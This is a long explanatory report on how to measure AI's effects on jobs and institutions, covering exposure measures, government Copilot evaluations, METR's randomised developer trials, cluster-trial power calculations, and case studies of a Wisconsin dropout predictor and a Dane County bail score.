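Economists who look for AI's effects on employment often compare occupations that AI affects more with those it affects less. This requires a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI, and at least three exist.

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. In a common version, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

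Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI is seen doing. In its study of labour-market impacts, Anthropic counts a task as covered if AI could theoretically do it and if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Anthropic gives automated use full weight and augmentative use half, then averages the results across the occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

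Anthropic's June survey measured self-reported exposure by asking respondents what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. They chose one of five bands, and Anthropic used the midpoint of each band.

An invented occupation, the event coordinator, shows how the three can disagree:

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use in the logs | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
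| Writing invitations and emails | 30% | 1 | People revise drafts with Claude | 0.5 |
| Entering guests' replies in a list | 10% | 1 | Software does it through the API | 1 |
| Comparing quotes in a booking system | 20% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Running the event on site | 40% | 0 | None | 0 |

Multiplying each score by its share of time and adding up gives the exposure of the whole job:

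- Theoretical: (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 50%
- Observed: (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 0) = 25%

Suppose a survey has bands 20 points wide. If 60 of 100 coordinators choose the band from 20% to 40% and the other 40 choose 40% to 60%, self-reported exposure, using the midpoint of each band, is (0.6 × 30%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 38%.

These figures differ without any of them being wrong. The theoretical score includes quotes that AI could help compare, even if nobody gives them to it. The observed score leaves out coordinators who use ChatGPT. The survey answers come from people who use AI a lot, some of whom may spend all day on emails and never run an event. The questions also differ, since someone who could work twice as fast with AI may not leave the task to it.

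Real data show the same order, with Anthropic's respondents reporting more exposure across occupations than the logs showed and less than the theoretical scores. In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. One reason observed exposure is lower than theoretical exposure is that some feasible tasks face legal or practical obstacles. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

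The theoretical scores reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so they are no longer a reliable upper limit. Observed exposure is more current, but it counts a task as covered whether or not the AI does it well. When Anthropic weighted coverage by success rates, data entry keyers and radiologists looked more affected than they had under a simple count of tasks, and teachers and software developers looked less affected. Exposure also doesn't show whether a worker gains or loses. An event coordinator who writes emails in half the time might organise more events, or the employer might hire fewer coordinators.

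### Work that happens between prompts

All these log measures depend on what counts as one use. This was fairly clear when people typed a question and read the reply, but it is much less clear with agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the June edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Counting prompts would make the chat look like much heavier use, although the agent may have done more of the work.

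API records are particularly hard to interpret because each one is a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, and Anthropic has no information linking them. A single step gives Claude little evidence of whether the whole job succeeded, which may partly explain why the January edition reports a lower success rate for the API (49%) than for Claude.ai (67%).

Anthropic now also labels what each conversation produces, such as a document or an app, and measures use in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. Conversations that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation. But token use is a noisy measure of the work's value. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

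Surveys may not fill the gap, because people cannot give a full account of work they have not read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Few other firms use agents this heavily, but those that come to do so will have the same difficulty.

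### Widespread use and little reported effect

The broadest evidence on firms comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on their firm's labour productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

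The sample is a strength of the study. Paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, so the researchers worked with established panels, three of them run by central banks. In the US and UK panels, respondents are unpaid and recruiters confirm their positions by telephone.

The 69% counts any firm that had at least one of several technologies, including robots and autonomous vehicles, and only 41% of firms generated text with language models. Estimates also vary widely with a survey's wording and timing. *Firm Data on AI* lists others that range from 5% of US businesses in early 2024 to 88% of organisations in a 2025 McKinsey survey. Weighting businesses by their number of employees raises the 5% to 9%. In the UK panel, use rose from 61% to 71% of firms within a year.

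AI can be widely adopted and still have little reported effect. If a tenth of a firm's staff save 2% of their time, the firm saves 0.2% of its total staff time, which no executive would notice in its sales per employee. The surveyed executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They judged its effects from memory, without a comparison group, so some may have missed real effects or credited them to something else. They also answered before most of the agents of 2026 existed.

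More recent interviews suggest another reason for the gap. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on conversations with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If so, a firm may use AI for a long time before it benefits much. These companies are all Anthropic's customers, so they may not be typical.

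Users report much larger effects when asked directly, but their answers depend on who they are. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff about tasks that suit AI. Among the adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. The staff may have better tools and more suitable tasks, or they may think more highly of their own product. To find out, a researcher would have to measure how long the same tasks take without AI.

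## Estimating effects at work with trials and comparison groups

To measure how long the same work takes without AI, an evaluator needs people who still work that way and who resemble the people using AI. If the benefits agency gave its assistant only to volunteers, selection bias could distort the result. Several methods give a fairer comparison, but most work only if the evaluator has a say in who gets the software and when.

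### Choosing a design

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system. Given enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including unmeasured traits such as enthusiasm. HM Treasury advises departments to look for a way to randomise before they consider other designs. Randomising is often easier with AI than with a new building, because an administrator controls who can log in. A trial also needs a clear outcome, a well-defined and large enough group of users, and a fairly stable product. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the result averages the effects of two different tools.

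If managers object to leaving people out, the agency can give every caseworker the assistant but randomise when they start. A draw decides who starts in March and who starts in September. The comparison lasts only six months, so this design cannot show slower effects, such as caseworkers forgetting the rules.

When everyone already has access to an assistant, for example because it came with the office software, the evaluator can randomise encouragement by offering training or reminders to half the staff. Suppose 60% of the encouraged caseworkers use the assistant, compared with 30% of the others, and the encouraged group takes 6 minutes less per decision on average. Encouragement changed the behaviour of only 30 people in 100, so those people must have saved an average of 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 minutes per decision. This holds only if encouragement affects decision times solely through use of the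 assistant. A training session that also refreshed people's knowledge of benefit law would break this assumption. The result applies to people who use the assistant only if encouraged, and they may differ from both enthusiasts and refusers. Because the effect is diluted to 30% of its size, the trial also needs about eleven times as many participants as one in which everybody in one group used the assistant and nobody in the other did.

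Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that got the system with the change in a group that did not, and it does not require randomisation. Suppose the agency's northern offices get the assistant first, and their average decision time falls from 180 minutes to 150. In the south it falls from 190 to 180 over the same months, perhaps because of a simpler claim form. The estimated effect is a reduction of 30 − 10 = 20 minutes. This estimate assumes that both regions would have improved by the same amount without the assistant, though they can start from different levels. Nobody can check that assumption directly, but the evaluator can check whether the regions moved together in earlier years, and should worry if the north went first because it was already hiring more staff.

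This design suits a staggered rollout, in which offices get the system in waves and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Offices that started early make a poor comparison for later waves if their staff are still getting faster with practice.

Evaluators can also estimate effects from a cut-off rule, a method known as regression discontinuity. Suppose the agency allows the assistant only for claims with up to 100 pages of evidence. Claims with 98 pages and 102 pages should be similar, so a sudden jump in decision times at 100 pages is probably due to the assistant. The agency needs many claims close to the limit, and caseworkers must not be able to remove a few pages to get under it. Even then, the estimate is weak evidence of the assistant's effect on a ten-page claim.

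Finally, there may be no comparison group. If every office gets the assistant on the same day as a new claim form and a new appeals procedure, the evaluator can use theory-based methods. Contribution analysis takes the theory of change and looks for evidence at each step, as well as for rival explanations. For example, the evaluator might check the logs to see whether caseworkers used the drafts, and check whether decisions sped up most for the kinds of claim that the assistant handles well. Outcome harvesting starts from changes that people have noticed and works backwards to their causes, which helps when nobody knew what to expect. These methods can support a judgement that the assistant contributed to faster decisions, but they do not give a precise figure for how much. They are also useful alongside a trial, because a trial may show that an assistant failed without showing why.

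### Three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Three British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot show how much study design matters. From autumn 2024, government departments tried out this AI assistant, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software.

The largest of these trials was the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), with 20,000 licences across 12 organisations. Towards the end, 7,115 users answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands ranging from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The researchers took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

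Despite its title, the study had no comparison group. Each user guessed how long the day's tasks would have taken without Copilot, and nobody timed any work. Only about a third of licence holders answered, and people who liked the tool may have been more willing to do so.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 staff with a Copilot licence and a comparison group of 2,535 staff without one. It sampled the comparison group to match the licence holders' grades and business areas. Both groups reported on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the analysts estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

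That figure depends heavily on one adjustment. The estimate was 10 minutes with no controls and 11 with controls for grade, age, job and health. It rose to 19 when the analysts also controlled for people's interest in AI. DWP explains that keen people may spend longer on such tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides part of the saving. This is plausible, and the department had chosen its full set of controls in advance. But the survey asked users to recall their initial interest after they had been using Copilot for months. If a good experience made people remember being keener than they were, the control is partly a result of Copilot, and adjusting for it can bias the estimate. The department had no baseline data to check whether this happened.

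The 19 minutes is also hard to interpret. DWP estimated a separate saving for each of eight tasks, from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information. These estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155. The headline figure therefore looks like an average per task, not a daily total, so it should not be compared with the other study's 26 minutes. By these estimates, someone who did all eight tasks daily would save 155 minutes, about a third of the working day, which is difficult to believe when only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour.

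The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relied mainly on diaries. For one week, 300 licence holders recorded what they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did the task only because Copilot was there, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. This is a sensible correction that other evaluators could copy. It changed the estimate for generating an image from an hour and a half saved to half an hour lost. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

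The department also watched 11 people do set tasks with or without Copilot, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for the others, and wrote better summaries. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. With only two or three people in each group, though, one strong or weak participant could account for a large difference.

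The evaluation found no robust evidence that these time savings raised productivity. Six non-users who worked alongside Copilot users also noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence against a gain, because the Department for Business and Trade collected little data on productivity. Some users said they spent the saved time on strategy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

| Evaluation | Comparison | Main result | What the design can support |
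|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | None | Users report saving 26 minutes a day | Many staff used Copilot and wanted to keep it |
| DWP | Non-users, surveyed once, after the rollout | 19 minutes, averaged over eight tasks | Users and non-users report different working times, perhaps because of Copilot |
| Department for Business and Trade | A handful of non-users | Savings on some tasks and losses on others | Some tasks, such as summarising reports, deserve a proper trial |

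The business department gave about 30% of its 1,000 licences to randomly chosen staff to make the pilot more representative. If it had also measured the work of similar staff who were not chosen in the draw, it would have had a small randomised trial at little extra cost.

### Who gained in customer support

An ordinary company rollout can provide stronger evidence than any of these surveys. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by online chat. The agents' employer introduced a GPT-3-based assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Because agents got access at different times, the researchers could compare how work changed for those who had just got the assistant and for those still waiting.

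The number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour, taken from company records, rose by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

One likely reason is that the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it passed on to newcomers what the experts knew. Agents seem to have retained some of this, since those who had worked with the assistant stayed faster during outages, when it gave them no suggestions.

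The study avoids the main problems of the Copilot surveys because nobody had to guess at a saving and many agents had a record from before they got the assistant. But the rollout order was not random, so the result still depends on the assumption that early and late agents would otherwise have changed in the same way. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the percentages may not apply to current tools. For the benefits agency, the pattern is more useful than the average. The agency should include new and experienced caseworkers among the groups it reports on separately, in case its best people's decisions get worse.

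### METR's trial of experienced developers

The experts in customer support gained little, and experienced programmers in one trial lost time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had each worked on a large open-source project (software whose code is public), for five years on average.

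Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each took.

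The trial randomised tasks instead of people, so every developer worked under both conditions. This helped it produce a usable result with only 16 participants. Its fixed task list also avoided a problem with some earlier studies, which measured output by counting lines of code or completed tasks. AI can make code longer without making it more useful, and people can split one job into three tasks.

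The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. The result was +19%, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. The raw times gave a slowdown of 34%, but by chance the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' own forecasts to correct for this.

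The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

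This casts doubt on two of the Copilot evaluations, which asked users for that same judgement. Civil servants may not overestimate by the same amount, though, because the sample was small and the work was very different.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
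- They knew their projects extremely well.
- The projects were large and complex, with over a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. A beginner on a small new project, or the same developers with better models, might have had the opposite result.

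### When people won't work without AI

After better models came out, METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time were −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, respectively, so both results are consistent with no effect.

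METR thinks these figures are too low. More and more developers turned down the trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

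The resulting bias could be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%. If the developer holds back the two tasks with the 80% saving because they would be miserable to do without AI, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because the developer removes those tasks before any are randomly assigned.

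Agents also made it hard for developers to say how long a task had taken, because the developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

METR is considering several remedies. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but the work would be less realistic. Randomising people instead of tasks would also stop developers from withholding tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might agree to join, and the trial would need more participants.

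METR has also used evidence that does not require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) estimated from Claude Code transcripts that seven members of its technical staff did AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI. It treats this as a soft upper bound on their productivity gain, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and finishing such a task ten times faster does not create ten times the value.

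METR (2026) therefore asked about value as well as speed in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

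The latest study has no comparison group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare it with. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace.

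The reasoning resembles contribution analysis. The team considered other explanations, was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

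METR's experience suggests that the benefits agency should run its trial early. Caseworkers who have never had the assistant will not mind waiting six months for it, but after a year of using it they may refuse to work without it.

### Spillovers between caseworkers

Suppose the agency randomises individual caseworkers, so that people with and without the assistant sit side by side. If the assistant saves its users 30 minutes per decision, but caseworkers without it save 10 minutes by copying well-written paragraphs from their neighbours' letters, the trial will show a difference of only 20 minutes and the agency will underestimate the benefit.

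Spillovers can also make the assistant look better than it is. If managers give the difficult claims to workers without the assistant, those workers may take 10 minutes longer per decision, and the measured difference grows to 40 minutes. In both cases, the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the assistant.

The usual solution is to randomise whole offices. Everyone in an office gets the assistant or nobody does, so copying and reshuffling stay within one arm of the trial. This gives a better estimate of what would happen if the agency adopted the assistant everywhere, but it does not show how large the spillovers are.

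To measure them, the evaluator can vary the share of people who get the assistant. The agency could randomly divide its offices into three groups, in which none, half or all of the caseworkers have it, and draw lots within the half-and-half offices. The average decision times might look like this:

| Offices | Caseworkers with the assistant | Caseworkers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | – | 180 minutes |
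| Half have it | 152 minutes | 172 minutes |
| Everyone has it | 150 minutes | – |

A trial within the half-and-half offices alone would suggest that the assistant saves 20 minutes. The other offices show that full adoption saves 30 minutes, and that caseworkers without the assistant save 8 minutes by working near people who have it (180 − 172). This design makes the estimates less precise, because each comparison uses only two-thirds of the offices.

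Neither design captures effects that reach every office. If the assistant leads to more appeals, the tribunal's queue gets longer for all claimants, including those whose caseworkers never used the assistant. A comparison between offices would miss that delay, so the agency also has to track the tribunal's waiting times.

### How many offices the agency needs

Randomising offices requires a larger trial. The starting point is the standard formula for comparing two averages when individuals are randomised:

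n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

- **n** is the number of people in each arm.
- **d** is the smallest effect that the trial should be able to detect, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's results are spread.
- **z₁** is 1.96 if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of announcing an effect, in either direction, when there is none.
- **z₂** is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

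To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the agency needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², or about 393 people per arm.

That number assumes that each caseworker provides independent information. People in the same office share a manager, local habits and a similar mix of claims, so the twentieth caseworker in an office adds less than the first. The evaluator corrects for this with the "design effect":

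D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people per office, and ρ (rho) is the intra-office correlation, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between offices. With offices of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, D = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the trial must be almost twice as large. The agency therefore needs 393 × 1.95, or about 766 people, in each arm, which means 39 offices per arm.

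The agency doesn't have that many people. Its 600 caseworkers work in 30 offices, so each arm can have at most 15 offices and 300 people. With 300 people per arm, the smallest effect the trial can detect is d = √(2 × 2.8² × 1.95 ÷ 300), or about 0.32 standard deviations. If caseworkers' average decision times have a standard deviation of 45 minutes, that is a saving of about 14 minutes. The trial would be large enough if the assistant saves half an hour, but it would probably miss a saving of nine minutes.

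Baseline data can reduce the sample that a trial needs, as HM Treasury points out. If caseworkers' earlier decision times correlate with their later ones at r, the required sample is multiplied by roughly 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the 766 people per arm fall to 276, or 14 offices. The agency could just manage this, although a trial with so few offices needs a slightly larger sample than the formula gives.

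A change in wrongful refusals is much harder to detect, because they are rare and each claim gives only a yes or a no. Suppose they rise from 3% of claims to 4%, which would affect 2,400 more people a year. By the equivalent formula for percentages, detecting that rise requires about 5,300 claims per arm, before any correction for offices, and experts would have to decide every refused claim again. If the agency checks only a few hundred claims, it could easily show that the assistant saves time and still miss the harm. It should publish the confidence interval for wrongful refusals, not just report that it found no significant increase.

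## Following an AI system through an institution

When a trial finds that an AI tool changed nothing, the tool may have been wrong, staff may have ignored it, or they may have followed it and made a decision that had no effect on anyone. Each problem needs a different remedy. To find the reason, an institutional case study follows one system from its output, through staff decisions, to what happens to the people concerned.

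### How to build the case

Political scientists call the core method process tracing. Like contribution analysis, it looks for evidence of each link between a tool and its outcomes. For software that flags pupils who may drop out of school, the links might be:

| Link | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Was the flag right? | Old flags, compared with who later dropped out |
| Attention | Did anyone see it? | Login records, watching staff at work |
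| Decision | Did staff do something they would not otherwise have done? | Case files, interviews, a comparison group |
| Outcome | Did it help the pupil? | Graduation records, a comparison group |

Watching people work can reveal problems that nobody thought to log. Managers at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, shadowed clinicians using AI Consult and found that its advice often came too late because the system slowed down when many clinics used it at once. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that testing before the launch had not revealed the slowdown, and that engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

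Case files show the order of events. The evaluator should read a random sample from beginning to end, and the cases that went worst. Looking from several positions also helps, because a manager, a clerk and a claimant see different parts of the process. For example, *The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026) studies data-driven welfare among benefit recipients, frontline staff and a city government.

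The evaluator then has to compare rival explanations. In 2007, Purdue University introduced Course Signals, software that warned students at risk of failing, and the university later reported better retention. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) recounts the subsequent criticism that students who stay at university longer take more courses, and so are more likely to take several that use the software. Staying longer could therefore explain their greater exposure to Course Signals, rather than result from it.

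Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. Suppose a school counsellor's file contains the note "phoned home after the alert". The evaluator might expect such a note in 60% of files if the alerts prompted the calls, and in 10% if counsellors would have phoned anyway. Finding the note multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 60 ÷ 10 = 6, so an evaluator who started at even odds would be about 86% confident in it. A note that says only "phoned home" is almost as likely under either explanation and barely changes the odds. If the call came before the alert, the alert cannot have caused it. The percentages are guesses, but writing them down forces the evaluator to decide what to expect under each explanation before opening the files.

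Finally, the evaluator should say how the case was chosen. A case picked because it ended in scandal can show how a system fails, but not how often. A failure is more informative when everything favoured success. Except for Australia's Robodebt scheme, the cases below come from institutions that, unusually, kept good records and let outsiders examine them. Their results are mostly disappointing, but the cases are not a representative sample, so they do not show that most such systems disappoint.

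### Dropout prediction in Wisconsin

In 2012 the US state of Wisconsin launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which used over 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to predict whether they would finish high school on time. Schools could log in to a website to see each pupil's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils from their scores to graduation.

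The predictions were good. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. Given one pupil who graduated and one who did not, the score ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. The scores overstated everyone's risk of dropping out, but that matters little if schools only use them to decide whom to help first.

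The researchers used the cut-off for the high-risk label to test whether the labels helped pupils. A pupil got that label if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6).

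This does not show that the system failed. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with a rise of 5 points, which would be a large success, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate also covers only borderline pupils, some of whom may have received help even with a moderate label.

The researchers could trace the scores as far as district logins, but what schools did next is mostly unknown. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, and the estimate covers only those districts, so a lack of logins cannot explain the weak result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Nobody can therefore tell whether flagged pupils got no extra help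 or got help that did not work. Perdomo and colleagues conjecture that schools lacked guidance and resources.

The label may also have done harm. A former pupil quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) objected that "you're already labeling them". If teachers expected less of pupils labelled high-risk, that could have offset some of the benefit of extra help, and the 4.8 points would be the net result. Testing this would take evidence beyond graduation records, such as interviews with teachers.

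Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as its size and local incomes. Each model then picked the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk. Of the pupils the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-level model. Many pupils in both groups did not graduate on time, so help that raised any pupil's chance of doing so by 5 percentage points would add the same number of on-time graduates in either group.

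The result depends on help working equally well in both groups, which nobody has tested. A school-level model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. Still, five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and the state did not need machine learning to identify those schools. Perdomo told The Markup that predictions about whole schools or districts were also easier to act on.

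Wisconsin stopped using the system in 2023. Perdomo and colleagues describe two earlier randomised trials of early-warning systems elsewhere, which also found little effect. In the larger one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grades did not change. Schools in that trial struggled to put the system into practice.

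### Why a better prediction may save few pupils

An invented school district shows how an accurate model can have a small effect. Of its pupils, 100 will drop out unless somebody helps them. The model flags 80 of the 100, staff reach half of those, and the help works for one in ten:

100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4 pupils stay in school

The district could pay for a better model that flags 90 of the 100. Staff would then reach 45 pupils, and 4.5 would stay, up from 4. If the district instead kept its current model and doubled the effect of the help, so that it worked for one in five, 8 would stay.

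This comparison slightly understates the value of improving the model, because doubling anything is a bigger change than going from 80 to 90. The numbers multiply, so a 12.5% improvement in any of them would save another half a pupil. But the model has little room left to improve. A perfect model would flag 100 pupils and save 5. Reaching every pupil the current model flags would save 8, and better help could save more.

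Some of the 4 pupils would have stayed even without the model. Suppose staff already knew that 60 of the 80 were in trouble. Without the model, they would have reached 30 of those 60, and 3 would have stayed. The model therefore accounts for only 1 of the 4.

Even that assumes staff have time for the extra pupils. If they can help only 30 with or without the model, it makes no difference unless it directs them to pupils who benefit more from help. An evaluator should therefore ask staff to list the pupils they are worried about before showing them the model's list. This takes little effort, but it cannot be done once staff have seen the scores.

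### A bail score in Dane County

Researchers had better evidence about decisions in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, because the county randomised whether officials saw a risk score. After an arrest, a court commissioner there decides whether the person can go free on a signature, called a signature bond, or must first deposit money, called cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula much simpler than today's AI, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

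The score sometimes seems to have tipped a decision. At one hearing reported by the Associated Press (2019), the commissioner called the case "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Someone who watched only that hearing might have concluded that the score determined the court's decisions.

The trial found a smaller influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the interim data. Decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the commissioner had not seen it and 25% when the commissioner had. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions.

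Whether the decisions became more accurate is harder to establish because of the "selective labels" problem. If the commissioner demands cash bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation gets around this, as an invented example with 100 people in each group shows:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 80 | 75 |
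| Of those, committed a new crime | 15 | 12 |
| Of those, committed no new crime | 65 | 63 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would commit a crime on a signature bond, though nobody knows that number. With the score, 3 fewer of these people got a signature bond, so 3 more must have got cash bail, which means the score prevented 3 mistakes. By the same reasoning, it added 2 mistakes of the other kind, in which people got cash bail unnecessarily.

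The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision. This assumption could fail when a commissioner mentions the assessment in open court, as in the hearing above, although learning about the score seems unlikely to change whether someone commits a crime.

In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the share of mistaken decisions. Always following the formula's recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's own decisions did. So would always following Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same information.

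*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results in January 2024. The score changed decisions moderately. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. But 28% of people whose scores were available to the commissioner were involved in new criminal activity before their case ended, compared with 27% of those whose scores were hidden, a difference that chance could explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

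Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the formula predicted risk badly. People with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself has little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

If the second explanation is right, even a perfect score could have made little difference. Among the people who scored 5, the decision changed for about 13 in 100. If 5% of those 13 behaved differently as a result, the outcome would change for only 0.65 people in 100. Detecting such a small change would take more than 70,000 hearings in each group. The Dane County researchers know what the commissioners decided, whereas the help that pupils received in Wisconsin's schools is unknown. But the commissioners' decisions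 may have been the wrong thing to improve.

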